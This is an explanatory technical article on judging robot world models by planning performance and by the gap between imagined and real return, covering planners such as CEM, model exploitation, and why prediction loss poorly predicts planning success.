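# Judging world models by planning performance and by the gap between imagined and real return

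## What it means to judge a world model by the control it enables

A world model is a learned model that takes the current state of an environment and an agent's action and predicts the next state, sometimes along with the reward. The name in its current sense goes back to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, though control engineers had already worked with models of dynamics for decades. Researchers now build world models for robots, driving and video games. Much of their appeal is that an agent that can try out actions in a model needs fewer trials in the world.

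One can judge a world model by its predictions, comparing the frames it forecasts with the frames a camera recorded, or by the control it enables, letting a program use the model to choose actions and measuring what those actions achieve when carried out. The two judgments can differ. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* that even models that faithfully predict the results of long action sequences do not always plan successfully. Judging by control produces two numbers, the return that a plan or policy actually gets and the error in the model's forecast of that return.

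### A robot that pushes a block

Suppose a robot has to push a T-shaped block across a table to a goal pose, which is a certain position and angle. At step t the environment is in a state s_t, which consists of the positions of the pusher and the block, the block's angle, and any relevant velocities. The robot takes an action a_t, a short move of the pusher. The environment then moves to state s_{t+1} with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), and the robot receives a reward r_t, for example 1 when the block reaches the goal pose and 0 at every other step. The states, actions, probabilities P, reward rule and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

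A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. The return of a run is its discounted sum of rewards,

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

With γ = 0.99, a robot that brings the block home at t = 20 earns about 0.82, and one that takes until t = 50 earns about 0.61, so the discount favours speed. The real return J is the average return of a plan or policy in the environment, and the imagined return Ĵ is the average return the world model predicts for it. The return gap is Ĵ − J. If the model predicts that a policy will succeed in nine runs out of ten and the robot succeeds in six, the gap without discounting is 0.3.

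A robot can rarely observe the state directly. Its camera images hide some things and distort others, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sets up its problem this way, and one of its test tasks is Push-T, a simulated block-pushing task. The pusher and the block start at random positions, and the target is a configuration that the pusher can reach within 25 steps. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) defines success on Push-T by the last step: the positions of the pusher and block, taken together, must be within 20 simulator units of the target, and the block's angle must be within 20 degrees.

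In studies like these, the "real" return comes from a physics simulator. Physical robots are slower and harder to reset, so evaluators sometimes score a planner without running the robot. Terver and colleagues did this with videos of a real robot arm, scoring their planner by the difference between its proposed actions and the recorded ones. This is useful evidence but not a closed-loop test, because the arm never carried out the planner's actions.

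### Planning, training and scoring

A world model can serve control in three ways, and "the control it enables" means something slightly different in each.

The most direct way to use a world model for control is search. A planner tries out candidate action sequences in the model and picks one. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the loop Yann LeCun proposed, in which the model predicts the future under each candidate, a cost module evaluates each prediction, and the planner executes only the first step of the lowest-cost plan before observing the world again and replanning. The model stays fixed when the task changes, so a robot that has learned how blocks slide can take a new goal pose without further training.

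A world model can also be used to train a policy, which acts inside the model while a learning algorithm improves it using the returns it gets there. Dreamer works this way, and DayDreamer applied the approach to physical robots, as *Physical AI* (2026) describes. After training, the robot follows the policy without any search while it acts.

Testing an existing general-purpose robot policy on hardware takes a lot of labour, so an evaluator may instead run it inside a video world model and count how often it seems to succeed. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the goal as agreement between the success rate inferred from the model's rollouts and the one measured on the robot, judged mainly by their correlation across policies and tasks. The two rates can correlate well without being equal. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds that predicted success rates do not always agree with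 real ones but still help in ranking policies.

For testing, these uses differ in how heavily they optimize against the model. A policy trained elsewhere has no particular tendency to find the model's mistakes, but a planner that compares thousands of candidates does. If the model wrongly predicts that a glancing blow will spin the block into place, the search will tend to pick that blow. This selection of actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them is called model exploitation. A model can therefore be adequate for scoring policies and poor for planning.

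### A goal image in place of a reward

Many recent world models do not include a reward. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on recorded trajectories without rewards. A pretrained, frozen encoder turns each camera image o into a list of numbers z, its latent representation. A predictor p then computes the next latent from recent latents and actions. The model never needs to generate future images.

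The task then arrives as an image o_g of the block where it should end up. The planner encodes the current image and the goal image, rolls the predictor forward under a candidate action sequence of length T, and computes a planning cost:

C = ‖ẑ_T − z_g‖², where ẑ_0 = enc(o_0), ẑ_{t+1} = p(ẑ_t, a_t), z_g = enc(o_g).

A low cost means that the predicted final latent lies close to the latent of the goal image. The negative of this cost serves as the return. It is undiscounted and depends only on the last step, though some planners add weighted terms for intermediate steps. The same model can serve any goal that can be photographed, but latent distance is only a proxy for the outcome one cares about, and two images may be close in latent space while the block is still 40 degrees from its target orientation.

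### How a planner finds a plan

The cross-entropy method, CEM for short, is the usual planner for these models. Zhang and Li give the settings that came with one released model for Push-T. A plan covers 30 environment steps, and each step's action is a pair of numbers, so the planner is looking for 60 numbers. It goes about it like this:

1. It starts with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences.
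2. It draws 300 sequences from the distribution.
3. It rolls each one through the world model and computes its planning cost.
4. It keeps the 10 sequences with the lowest cost, the *elites*.
5. It refits the mean and spread of the Gaussian to the elites, and returns to step 2 for another round.

After 30 rounds the planner has scored 9,000 sequences for a single plan. It selects among them using only the model's predictions, without acting in the environment. It then returns the mean of the last 10 elites, a new sequence that the model has never scored. The elites are usually similar by then, so averaging them does no harm. But if some of them take the pusher round the block to the left and others to the right, their average may run the pusher straight into the block.

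These settings vary between studies. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 30 rounds of 300 sequences but keeps 30 elites. Zhou and colleagues timed a much smaller search, 10 rounds of 100, which took 53 seconds on one workstation graphics card. The search budget, meaning the number of sequences scored per plan, can change success rates a good deal even with the same model, so a reported success rate means little without it.

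Gradient-based planning is cheaper. A neural network is differentiable, so one can ask how the planning cost would change if the third push went slightly further left. The planner starts from one random action sequence, rolls it through the model, computes C, and moves every action a little way downhill:

a_t ← a_t − η ∂C/∂a_t,

where η sets the size of the step. Then it repeats. Agrawal and colleagues take 100 such steps, which means 100 rollouts with a backward pass each, against CEM's 9,000 rollouts. The weakness is local minima. If the pusher sits on the wrong side of the block, every small change to its path may make the predicted outcome worse, even though a long detour would solve the task. Terver and colleagues saw this pattern across tasks: gradient planners did very well at reaching tasks where heading straight for the goal works, and very poorly on mazes and on Push-T.

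With either method, the robot can execute the whole plan without using new observations, or it can replan. In replanning, also known as model predictive control, the planner optimizes a sequence of H actions, the robot executes the first K, the camera takes a new image, and the planner starts again from that image. Agrawal and colleagues plan five actions and execute one. Because each new plan begins from a real observation, prediction errors do not accumulate over the whole episode, and the next plan can correct a bad push.

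Details like these matter when comparing published numbers. For DINO-WM on Push-T, Zhou and colleagues report that planning by gradient descent succeeded in 28% of episodes, while Agrawal and colleagues report 76%. The first figure comes from executing one plan to the end, and the second from replanning with a better optimizer and a cost that also counts the intermediate steps. The two figures therefore reflect the planning setup as well as the world model.

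Replanning also makes it unclear which outcome the imagined return forecasts. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that the planner scores the state at step H while the controller executes only a prefix of the plan, so the controller never follows any single plan as far as the state being scored. To measure the gap for such a planner, a tester has to execute some plans in full or compare forecast and outcome over the executed prefix alone.

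### Two criteria, each incomplete

When a planner minimises a cost, the return is minus the cost, so imagined return minus real return equals real cost minus predicted cost, C_real − C_pred. To measure this gap, Agrawal and colleagues run the plan in the simulator, encode the final image with the model's own encoder, and take its distance to the goal latent as the real cost. A positive gap means that the plan ended further from the goal than the model predicted. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, call the same quantity optimism. Its unit is squared distance in one latent space, so a gap of 15 does not convert to centimetres and is not comparable with a gap of 15 under a different encoder.

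A large gap does not by itself make a model bad at choosing. Take three plans with real costs 10, 14 and 18, and a model that predicts 2, 6 and 10. Every forecast is 8 too low, and the model still puts the best plan first. More generally, write ε(a) for the gap on plan a, so that C_pred(a) = C_real(a) − ε(a). Let â be the plan with the lowest predicted cost in some fixed pool and a* the one with the lowest real cost. Since C_pred(â) ≤ C_pred(a*),

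C_real(â) − C_real(a*) ≤ ε(â) − ε(a*).

The left side is the regret, the return lost by picking â. Liu and colleagues conclude that it can never exceed the spread of the errors across the pool, and that an error common to all plans cancels. Something similar happens with real robots. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two video world models both made manipulation tasks look easier than they were, but one tracked the real differences between policies better than the other. This is consistent with the algebra, though the evidence is thin, with three policies and five real runs of each per task.

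The opposite failure is a model whose gap is near zero but which is no use for control. In the example above, a model that predicts 14 for every plan has an average gap of exactly zero and cannot tell the plans apart. Zhang and Li measured something close to this on Push-T. They executed the candidates from the last round of a small search, then ranked them by the latent distance of the images they had actually led to. This ranking doesn't use the predictor, so predicted and real cost are the same and the gap is zero by construction. On a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random, one released model's regret fell only from 0.58 with predicted outcomes to 0.53 with true ones, because latent distance was itself a poor guide to whether the block had reached its pose. For a goal-image planner, real return should therefore mean success at the task, not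 the real latent cost.

The gap can also be small because the plans stay close to recorded data. Liu and colleagues used one frozen model to score two sets of plans for steering a simulated ant-like robot through a maze. The average optimism was 1.9 for action sequences copied from recorded data and 17.4 for sequences produced by a long gradient search. Yet the plans selected from the recordings using the model ended further from the goal, with an error of 30.1 against 24.3. The recorded sequences started from similar situations but did not take this robot's goal into account. Ranking the two sources by gap alone would have favored the worse one.

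Real return also has limitations. It depends on both the model and the planner, and frequent replanning can hide many bad choices. It also doesn't show what would happen under a stronger optimizer, whereas a gap between imagined and real return that widens as the search continues, without better outcomes, is a sign of model exploitation. Some decisions also have to be made before the robot moves, such as whether to let it try a plan or leave the block to a slower controller that is known to work. Ranking the plans correctly is not enough for these decisions, because the best of a bad set may still knock the block off the table, so the predicted return itself has to be reliable.

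## Measuring the gap between imagined and real return

To find out how reliable a model's predicted returns are, a tester plans in the model, carries out the plans and compares forecast with outcome. The procedure goes like this:

1. Fix a set of start states, with goals where the task has them, before seeing any results. In a simulator it is enough to save the random seed behind each layout.
2. From each start state, optimize a plan or policy in the world model, using the planner settings meant for deployment.
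3. Roll the final plan through the model and record its imagined return Ĵ.
4. Reset the environment to the same start state, execute the plan, and record the real return J over the same number of steps with the same discount.
5. Subtract to get the return gap, Ĵ − J.
6. Repeat with several independently trained models, and report the mean gap with an interval that covers both models and episodes.

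Step 3 uses a fresh rollout because the score from the search may belong to a different plan, as it does when CEM returns the average of its elites. If the model is stochastic, one rollout isn't enough, because the same action sequence gets a different imagined return each time. *Second Thoughts* (2026) averages repeated rollouts with independent noise and measures how much the return varies while the actions stay fixed. The same method works here, and if the environment is random, the plan also needs repeated executions.

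The interval in step 6 can be too narrow if you treat episodes run on the same model as independent, because those episodes share the model's errors. Suppose three trained models, tested for ten episodes each, have average gaps of 1, 2 and 6, for an overall mean of 3. Treating the thirty episodes as independent can give a tight interval around 3, but there are only three independent draws of model error. A 95% t-interval over the three averages runs from −3.6 to 9.6. It includes zero, so we can't tell from it whether such models are optimistic on average. Episodes are the right unit only when the question is about one particular model, such as the one about to be deployed on a robot.

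### Three plans and two models

The choice of plans matters as much as how the gap is calculated. For example, two models might each predict the returns of the same three plans from the same start state.

| Plan | Real return | Model A predicts | Gap of A | Model B predicts | Gap of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 9 | 3 | −3 |

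Model A's average gap is 3.7. A planner using it picks plan 3, which has a gap of 9 and earns 6. Plan 2 would have earned 11, so the regret is 5. Model B is badly calibrated, with an average gap of −4.3, but it ranks plan 2 first, so its regret is zero. Choosing the model with the smaller average gap would mean choosing Model A, which is worse for planning.

Model A fails because it ranks plan 3 above plan 2, although plan 3 earns much less in the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formalizes model exploitation as this kind of reversal, a "value inversion". Calibration still matters when the robot can fall back on a trusted controller that would earn, say, 8. Model B predicts only 6 for its best plan, so the robot would use the controller and miss the 3 extra points the plan would have earned. Model A predicts 15 for plan 3, so the robot would follow that plan and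 earn 2 points less than the controller would.

The average over a pool also counts plans that no planner would execute. The gap on the optimized plan is the one that a deployed planner will experience, and it is usually larger, partly because picking the highest forecast favours forecasts that err upward. Fixed plans, taken from recorded data or from a policy trained without the model, show how accurate the model is when nothing has searched for its weak spots. It is worth measuring both. In the example, the difference between 9 and 3.7 is what selection adds, and the ant-maze comparison by Liu and colleagues has the same form. (For a set of policies given in advance, testers more often compare imagined and real success rates.)

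The mean signed gap shows whether the model is too optimistic overall, but gaps of +5 and −5 on two plans cancel out. The mean absolute gap shows how far off a typical forecast is, but not in which direction. Signed gaps can also cancel over time. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) tracked the value estimates of TD-MPC2, a method that learns a world model and a value function and plans with both. On a task in which a simulated dog has to run, the estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end, so a signed average over all of training could have come out near zero. It also helps to check the sign convention, because elsewhere in the paper Spieler and Behnke subtract predicted from actual return, which makes the difference negative for an optimistic model.

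### Open-loop execution and replanning

If the robot executes a whole plan without new observations, the imagined and real returns are for the same actions, so one can be subtracted directly from the other. But few systems run this way, and feedback changes the real return. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compared a planner that saw only the first observation and then planned from its own predicted states with one that replanned from a real observation at every step. With the same five-step rollout, the first succeeded in 23% of episodes and the second in 30%.

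A replanning controller never completes the plan it scored, so a tester can instead compare the forecast made at step t with the discounted return the controller collects from step t onward. This is a reasonable check on whether the forecast can support a decision, but it mixes errors in the forecast with the effects of replanning. Later replanning may repair a bad plan and make the gap look small even though the forecast for that plan was wrong. It can also abandon a good plan halfway.

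*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) reports something like the second case in a setting where the dynamics could not be at fault, because the planner rolled out its candidates in the true simulator. The planner used MPPI, a sampling method like CEM that executes a weighted average of its candidates, to optimize a reward learned from preference labels. At each step it scored 256 variations, each 20 steps long, on the actions of a policy cloned from demonstrations. Bakshi and Bose then optimized more aggressively by giving more weight to the top-scored candidates, and compared the true return of the episode the robot executed with the learned reward's estimate for that episode.

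On a drawer-opening task with a reward trained on 500 synthetic labels, harder search cut the true return from 707 to 504 while the estimated return rose, a familiar result of an optimizer finding states that the reward overrates. On a plate-sliding task, the true return fell from 950 to 436, and the estimate for the executed episode fell too. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the planner repeatedly choosing plans that score well at first but no longer do once it replans, though they say they have not proved this. Scoring only the executed trajectory can therefore miss the problem, so testers also need to log the forecasts made at each planning step.

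### Short horizons and learned values

A planner usually looks ahead far less than a full episode. If the imagined return covers 20 steps, the real return must cover the same 20 steps, and even a perfect match between them may not indicate a good return over the full episode. Bakshi and Bose ran their planner on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with the true dynamics and the true reward, so the 20-step gap was zero by construction for any plan carried out exactly as it was scored. Harder search still lowered the episode return from 575 to 396, below the cloned policy's 502, because the robot moved in ways that earned high reward for 20 steps and then fell.

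They call this loss the *horizon gap*. At each step, it is the long-run benefit of taking the planner's action and then following the cloned policy, minus the plan's benefit within the window. On the plate-sliding task, too, choosing among candidates increased return within the window, and the loss came from the horizon gap.

To see past the window, many planners add a learned terminal value V̂, an estimate of the return still to come after the last planned step:

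Ĵ = r̂_0 + γ r̂_1 + … + γ^(H−1) r̂_(H−1) + γ^H V̂(ẑ_H)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward and ẑ_H is the predicted latent state after H steps. Any error in the value estimate V̂ is multiplied by γ^H in the gap. For TD-MPC2's three-step plans and γ = 0.99, that factor is 0.97, so almost all of the error remains. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average discounted return over 100 episodes. The error was 15% for a hopper with four action dimensions and 231% for a trotting dog with 36. On two tasks for a humanoid with 61 action dimensions, it was 746% and 2,159%.

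Those percentages refer to the return of the learned policy acting alone, which is what the value function is meant to estimate. TD-MPC2 does much better with its planner on. In Spieler and Behnke's tests, it scored 933 on a dog-walking task with planning and 298 without. A value that badly overestimates the policy's return could therefore be close to the planner's return, or even below it. A report of the gap should state which controller earned the real return after step H.

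A bad value function does not imply a bad dynamics model either. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows this in a small two-dimensional world where the next state is the current state plus the action. Training used these true dynamics but cut rollouts off after 10 steps, although the full task lasts 30. The value estimates exploded and learning failed. Some states appeared only at the end of rollouts, so training used their values as targets but never corrected them. Correcting the estimates at those states alone solved the problem.

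### Tracing the gap to the dynamics model

A tester who records observations during execution can split the gap. After running the plan's H steps without replanning, encode the observations into latents z_0, …, z_H, and apply the model's own reward and value networks to them. Call the result J̃. It differs from Ĵ only in that it uses the states the robot reached instead of the states the model predicted. In a deterministic environment,

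Ĵ − J = (Ĵ − J̃) + (J̃ − J).

The first bracket comes from the dynamics model and the second from the reward and value networks. If the robot's observations under plan 3 above gave J̃ = 13, the dynamics model would account for 2 of the 9 points and the other networks for 7. Both brackets are worth reporting because they can have opposite signs. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes an indirect effect that the first bracket includes. Even when the reward model is accurate at every step, its estimates get worse over a long rollout because its input latent states become increasingly wrong.

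With a simulator, one can instead replace parts of the model with the ground truth. Bakshi and Bose replaced the dynamics and the reward separately. The table gives true episode returns under hard search on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and on the drawer task.

| Dynamics | Reward | HalfCheetah | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 980 | 1,090 |
| Learned | True | 688 | 1,013 |
| True | Learned | 262 | 504 |
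| Learned | Learned | 255 | 650 |

With the true reward, using learned dynamics instead of the true simulator lowered the return by 292 points on HalfCheetah and 77 on the drawer task. With the learned reward, it lowered the return by only 7 points on HalfCheetah and raised it on the drawer task. Each return is an average over only 10 to 20 runs, so the increase on the drawer task may be noise. Still, the loss from learned dynamics clearly depends on which other parts are learned, so a loss measured with one reward doesn't apply to another.

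### Optimism of about two on a navigation task

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, measured the gap to test the concern that planners using the model's gradients exploit its errors more than sampling planners do. Successive convexification, which uses these gradients, repeatedly approximates the planning problem around the current plan by a simpler convex problem and solves that. Younger started it from either the previous step's plan or a freshly sampled one, and compared both versions with MPPI and CEM.

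A simulated robot drives towards a goal while avoiding hazards, for at most 1,000 steps. Its reward at each step is how much closer it gets to the goal, plus 1 if it reaches the goal, which then moves. Touching a hazard ends the episode. The models learned only from logged data. Every planner replanned at each step, so the imagined return was the sum of discounted predicted rewards over the N planned steps plus a terminal value, and the real return was what the controller received from that step on.

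When an episode stops at step 1,000, the real return leaves out later rewards that the forecast includes. Younger therefore used only steps at least 299 steps before the episode's end. With γ = 0.99, rewards beyond that point have a weight of less than 5%, since 0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495.

Every planner was optimistic, and by similar amounts:

| Planning horizon N | Range of the mean gap across the four planners |
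|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

These gaps are large, given that on the easier of the two tasks, with N = 10, successive convexification from a sampled plan earned at most about 1.9 per episode at any of the safety margins tested. This planner's gap was never more than 0.02 above the range of the two sampling planners, which is good evidence that it exploits these models no more than sampling does. It is weaker evidence that none of the four planners exploits the models, because all of them optimize against the model and the comparison includes no unoptimized plans.

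Younger attributes the optimism to the terminal value, which was fitted to an upper expectile. An ordinary squared-error fit penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but an expectile fit with its parameter set to 0.7 weights underestimates at 0.7 and overestimates at 0.3. The fitted value therefore settles above the average and approximates the return of the better actions in the data. It also includes the whole goal bonus, which Younger removed from the reward network's training targets. The explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by refitting the value with an ordinary average. A difference in behaviour may also contribute, because the planner keeps a safety margin around hazards, which lowers its return, while the value reflects logged actions that kept no such margin.

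The dependence on N doesn't establish where the optimism comes from. A terminal-value error of constant size would contribute less as the horizon grows, because its weight γ^N falls from 0.90 at N = 10 to 0.74 at N = 30. The measured optimism rose instead, which could mean that dynamics errors build up over longer rollouts. But differences between models could also explain the rise, because Younger trained a separate model for each horizon. The figures for N = 10 also pool six models from two tasks, while the other two rows come from one model each.

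The 299-step rule may also make the average gap in the table smaller than the true one. About two thirds of the hazard contacts happened in the first 300 steps, and episodes that end that early contribute almost nothing to the average, although the forecasts just before contact were quite possibly optimistic. Only the episodes that run out of time need the rule. After a hazard contact the robot can receive no further reward, so the received return is complete and the average could include those steps.

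### Small differences on Acrobot Swingup

Spieler and Behnke also worried that their planner, Dream-MPC, might exploit its world model. The planner takes action sequences from a learned policy and improves them by gradient ascent through the model. They tested for this in a version built on Dreamer that plans 15 steps ahead from camera images and replans at every step. The task was Acrobot Swingup, in which a motor at the middle joint of a two-link pendulum has to swing it upright. This is hard for a dynamics model to predict because the pendulum's motion is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly.

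Across three seeds with ten episodes each, the paper describes the differences between actual and predicted return as "quite small". It plots them but gives no number in the text. It concludes that the policy may not exploit the model, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning are the reasons.

Dream-MPC's planner, however, tests the model only lightly. It refines five candidates with one gradient step each, and they stay close to the policy's own actions. This takes 75 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's sampling planner. The returns were also low, with Dream-MPC averaging 147 out of a possible 1,000 on this task in the same Dreamer version. A model can be accurate for a pendulum that mostly fails to swing up and still be wrong about the states near the top. Finally, the planner's objective combines predicted rewards with a learned value, so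 a small overall difference could come from accurate dynamics or from errors that offset each other.

Spieler and Behnke also tested more search on a different set of trained agents, varying the number of candidates, gradient steps and planned steps. Taking more gradient steps or planning more steps ahead sometimes lowered the real return, which they think may be due to an inaccurate model. They recorded performance in this test but not predicted return. Recording both from the same start states at each search budget would show whether the predicted return rose as the real return fell.

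## Why prediction loss cannot replace the planning test

Measuring the return gap requires planning from many start states and executing the plans. Prediction loss is much easier to measure, because a tester can compute it on held-out recordings without a simulator or a robot. Cheung and He (2026) note in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* that developers of latent world models routinely use prediction loss to choose between checkpoints and to justify changes in architecture.

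Suppose the recordings contain N transitions, each with a state s_i, an action a_i and the state s′_i that followed. The two usual losses are based on

log-likelihood = (1/N) Σ log P̂(s′_i | s_i, a_i)

squared error = (1/N) Σ ‖ŝ′_i − s′_i‖²

where P̂ is the model's transition probability and ŝ′_i its predicted next state. If the model outputs a Gaussian with a fixed spread, maximizing the first is the same as minimizing the second. Latent models compute the squared error between latents. The usual justification for training this way is the simulation lemma, which bounds the return gap in terms of model error.

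Both quantities are averages over the recorded transitions, but a decision may depend on very few of them. Suppose that in 1,000 transitions from the block-pushing task, the pusher moves through empty space in 990 and touches the block in 10. Model A has a squared error of 0.02 on every transition, so its loss is 0.02. Model B has a squared error of 0.01 on the free moves and 0.9 on the contacts, so its loss is 0.0189. Model B has the lower loss, but a planner using it can't predict what any push will do.

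Averaging prediction error over the coordinates of the state has the same weakness. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small gridworld in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve state coordinates matter for the task, and the other six describe things like a colour and two distractor objects. They made models by adding noise to the true dynamics, so they knew where each model's errors were. One model with noise only on the irrelevant coordinates had a total error of 0.151 and succeeded in 97% of episodes, as often as a noise-free model. Another, with most of its harmful noise on the relevant coordinates, had a total error of 0.152 and succeeded in 37%.

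Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant coordinates. This difference comes partly from the setup, since the planner looked only at the relevant coordinates and scored them with the exact value function. Error on the relevant coordinates is also hard to use elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate from a learned model which coordinates matter and reported a negative result.

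### The cartpole and half-cheetah experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020), which predates the current latent models and named the problem. Training maximizes the likelihood of the next state under the model, but the controller then uses the model to maximize reward.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compares each model's likelihood on three datasets with the reward a CEM planner earned using that model, averaged over ten trials. It covers 1,000 models for cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot. Models with higher likelihood on expert data tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the whole state space. A plausible reason is that a good controller visits only a small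 part of the state space, and expert data test the model there. However, collecting expert data requires a controller that already does the task well.

On cartpole, Lambert and colleagues also re-ran the controller after every training epoch. With models that output probability distributions, reward peaked and then declined, while validation loss was still improving slowly at epoch 500. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore have missed the one with the highest reward.

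They then looked for a model with high likelihood and low reward. Starting from a cartpole model that earned 176, they changed only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, using an evolutionary optimizer that minimized reward and heavily penalized any drop in validation likelihood. Reward fell to 98 over five trials, while likelihood rose slightly. This shows that likelihood doesn't determine reward, even on data from the model's own controller. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the optimizer was searching for one.

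"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" proposes weighting each training transition by its closeness to the optimal trajectory, so that the model is most accurate where a good controller would go. On cartpole, this improved performance when there was little training data. Training only on points very close to the trajectory reduced performance, because a planner that samples its actions strays into states the model has learned little about. The larger flaw is that the weights require knowing the optimal trajectory in advance, and the model is usually needed to find that trajectory.

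### Training a model for the decision

Other researchers have tried to align the two objectives without knowing the answer beforehand. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers and sorted them into four families:

- Distribution correction adjusts for training on the wrong samples. One method trains a classifier to tell real transitions from imagined ones and uses its output to reweight imagined rewards.
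- Control as inference treats learning the model and improving the policy as a single problem of probabilistic inference, and derives both objectives from it.
- Value equivalence requires the model to produce the same value estimates as the real environment, even if its predicted states are wrong in other respects.
- Differentiable planning makes the planner itself differentiable, so that training can adjust the model and the policy towards the same objective.

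Value equivalence is the most common of these, and it makes a next-state loss misleading by design. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a dynamics model trained so that a value function gives the right value at each predicted latent, even if the latent doesn't match the encoder's. The model had larger latent errors over 16-step rollouts and smaller value errors than a version trained to predict latents, and it still reached the goal. The comparison covers only successful episodes, so it shows that planning can succeed despite a large latent error, but not how often. The value error also compares one learned value with another, and both could be wrong in the same way.

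Changing the training objective doesn't reliably improve control. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) trained latent models with six objectives on four tasks, in 72 runs. Some objectives made the models better at predicting how the effects of different actions differ. But in closed-loop tests of two of these objectives, the researchers couldn't confirm any gain over ordinary squared-error training with the same budget.

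### Loss and planning success in recent models

Cheung and He trained LeWorldModel, a released latent model, for five more epochs. On Push-T, the first epoch cut one-step prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four epochs, error kept falling in every run, but success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 checkpoints saved from the end of the first epoch onward, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. With the starting model included, it was −0.88.

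The strong correlation depends entirely on a single step, from the starting model to the first epoch. The weak one comes from checkpoints whose success rates differ by less than the test can detect, since each evaluation used 50 trajectories and could at best detect differences of about 4 to 7 points. Loss therefore did not help in choosing among the late checkpoints, though the test could have missed a small benefit from the later epochs. The gain in success from a given cut in error also varied between tasks. On TwoRoom, where a point has to pass through a doorway, error fell by 93% and success changed by −0.7 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +3.1.

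Part of the explanation is that cost errors common to all plans cancel when a planner compares them, while errors common to all the predicted latents cancel only partly. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, split the prediction error for each candidate into a part r̄ shared by all candidates from the same start and a part specific to that candidate. If only the shared part is present, the predicted latent is z_k + r̄, where z_k is the true outcome of plan k, and the planning cost becomes

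‖z_k + r̄ − z_g‖² = ‖z_k − (z_g − r̄)‖².

An error r̄ shared by all plans affects the planner as if the goal had moved by −r̄. In one dimension, suppose the goal is at 0 and two plans end at 10 and 14. A shared error of 1 gives squared-distance costs of 121 and 225, so the planner still picks the better plan. A shared error of −13 gives costs of 9 and 1, so it picks the worse one. Small shared errors therefore have little effect on which plan is chosen, but the squared prediction loss counts them in full.

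Lu and colleagues continued training six released models with three recipes each. At every test state they froze 128 candidate plans from the planner's last round and executed them all in the simulator, so every model chose from the same plans. Prediction error fell in all 18 cases, but the choice of plan improved significantly in only 7. Across the cases, the reduction in error had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the improvement in choice, which makes it a useful signal, though weaker than the 0.82 they found for the part of the cost error that can change the order of candidates. Measuring that part takes 128 executions per state, so it can't serve as a low-compute substitute for planning.

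Min and colleagues tested the same split on four other model families. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, the shared part made up most of the squared error. In six of those, correcting only the candidate-specific part ranked plans better than correcting only the shared part, even though more total error remained. But in a separate study with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on Push-T and on Reacher, an arm-reaching task, so a tester can't simply discard shared error.

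Another problem with latent losses is that the model defines the space in which it is scored. An encoder can make prediction easy by giving every image nearly the same latent, but a planner then cannot tell states apart. Min and colleagues report that removing the regularizer that keeps LeWorldModel's latents spread out cut prediction error by four orders of magnitude but lowered success on every task.

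The distance to the goal can also change the relationship between prediction loss and planning performance. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three LeWorldModel checkpoints on TwoRoom, with 50 episodes per setting. The prediction errors below are fractions of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Success, goal 25 steps away | Success, goal 100 steps away |
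|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier run | 0.83 | 78% | 80% |
| Original release | 0.41 | 84% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected run | 0.12 | 94% | 26% |

For nearby goals, planning success rises as prediction error falls, although the difference between 84% and 94% isn't statistically established. For distant goals, the model with the highest prediction error succeeds far more often than the others.

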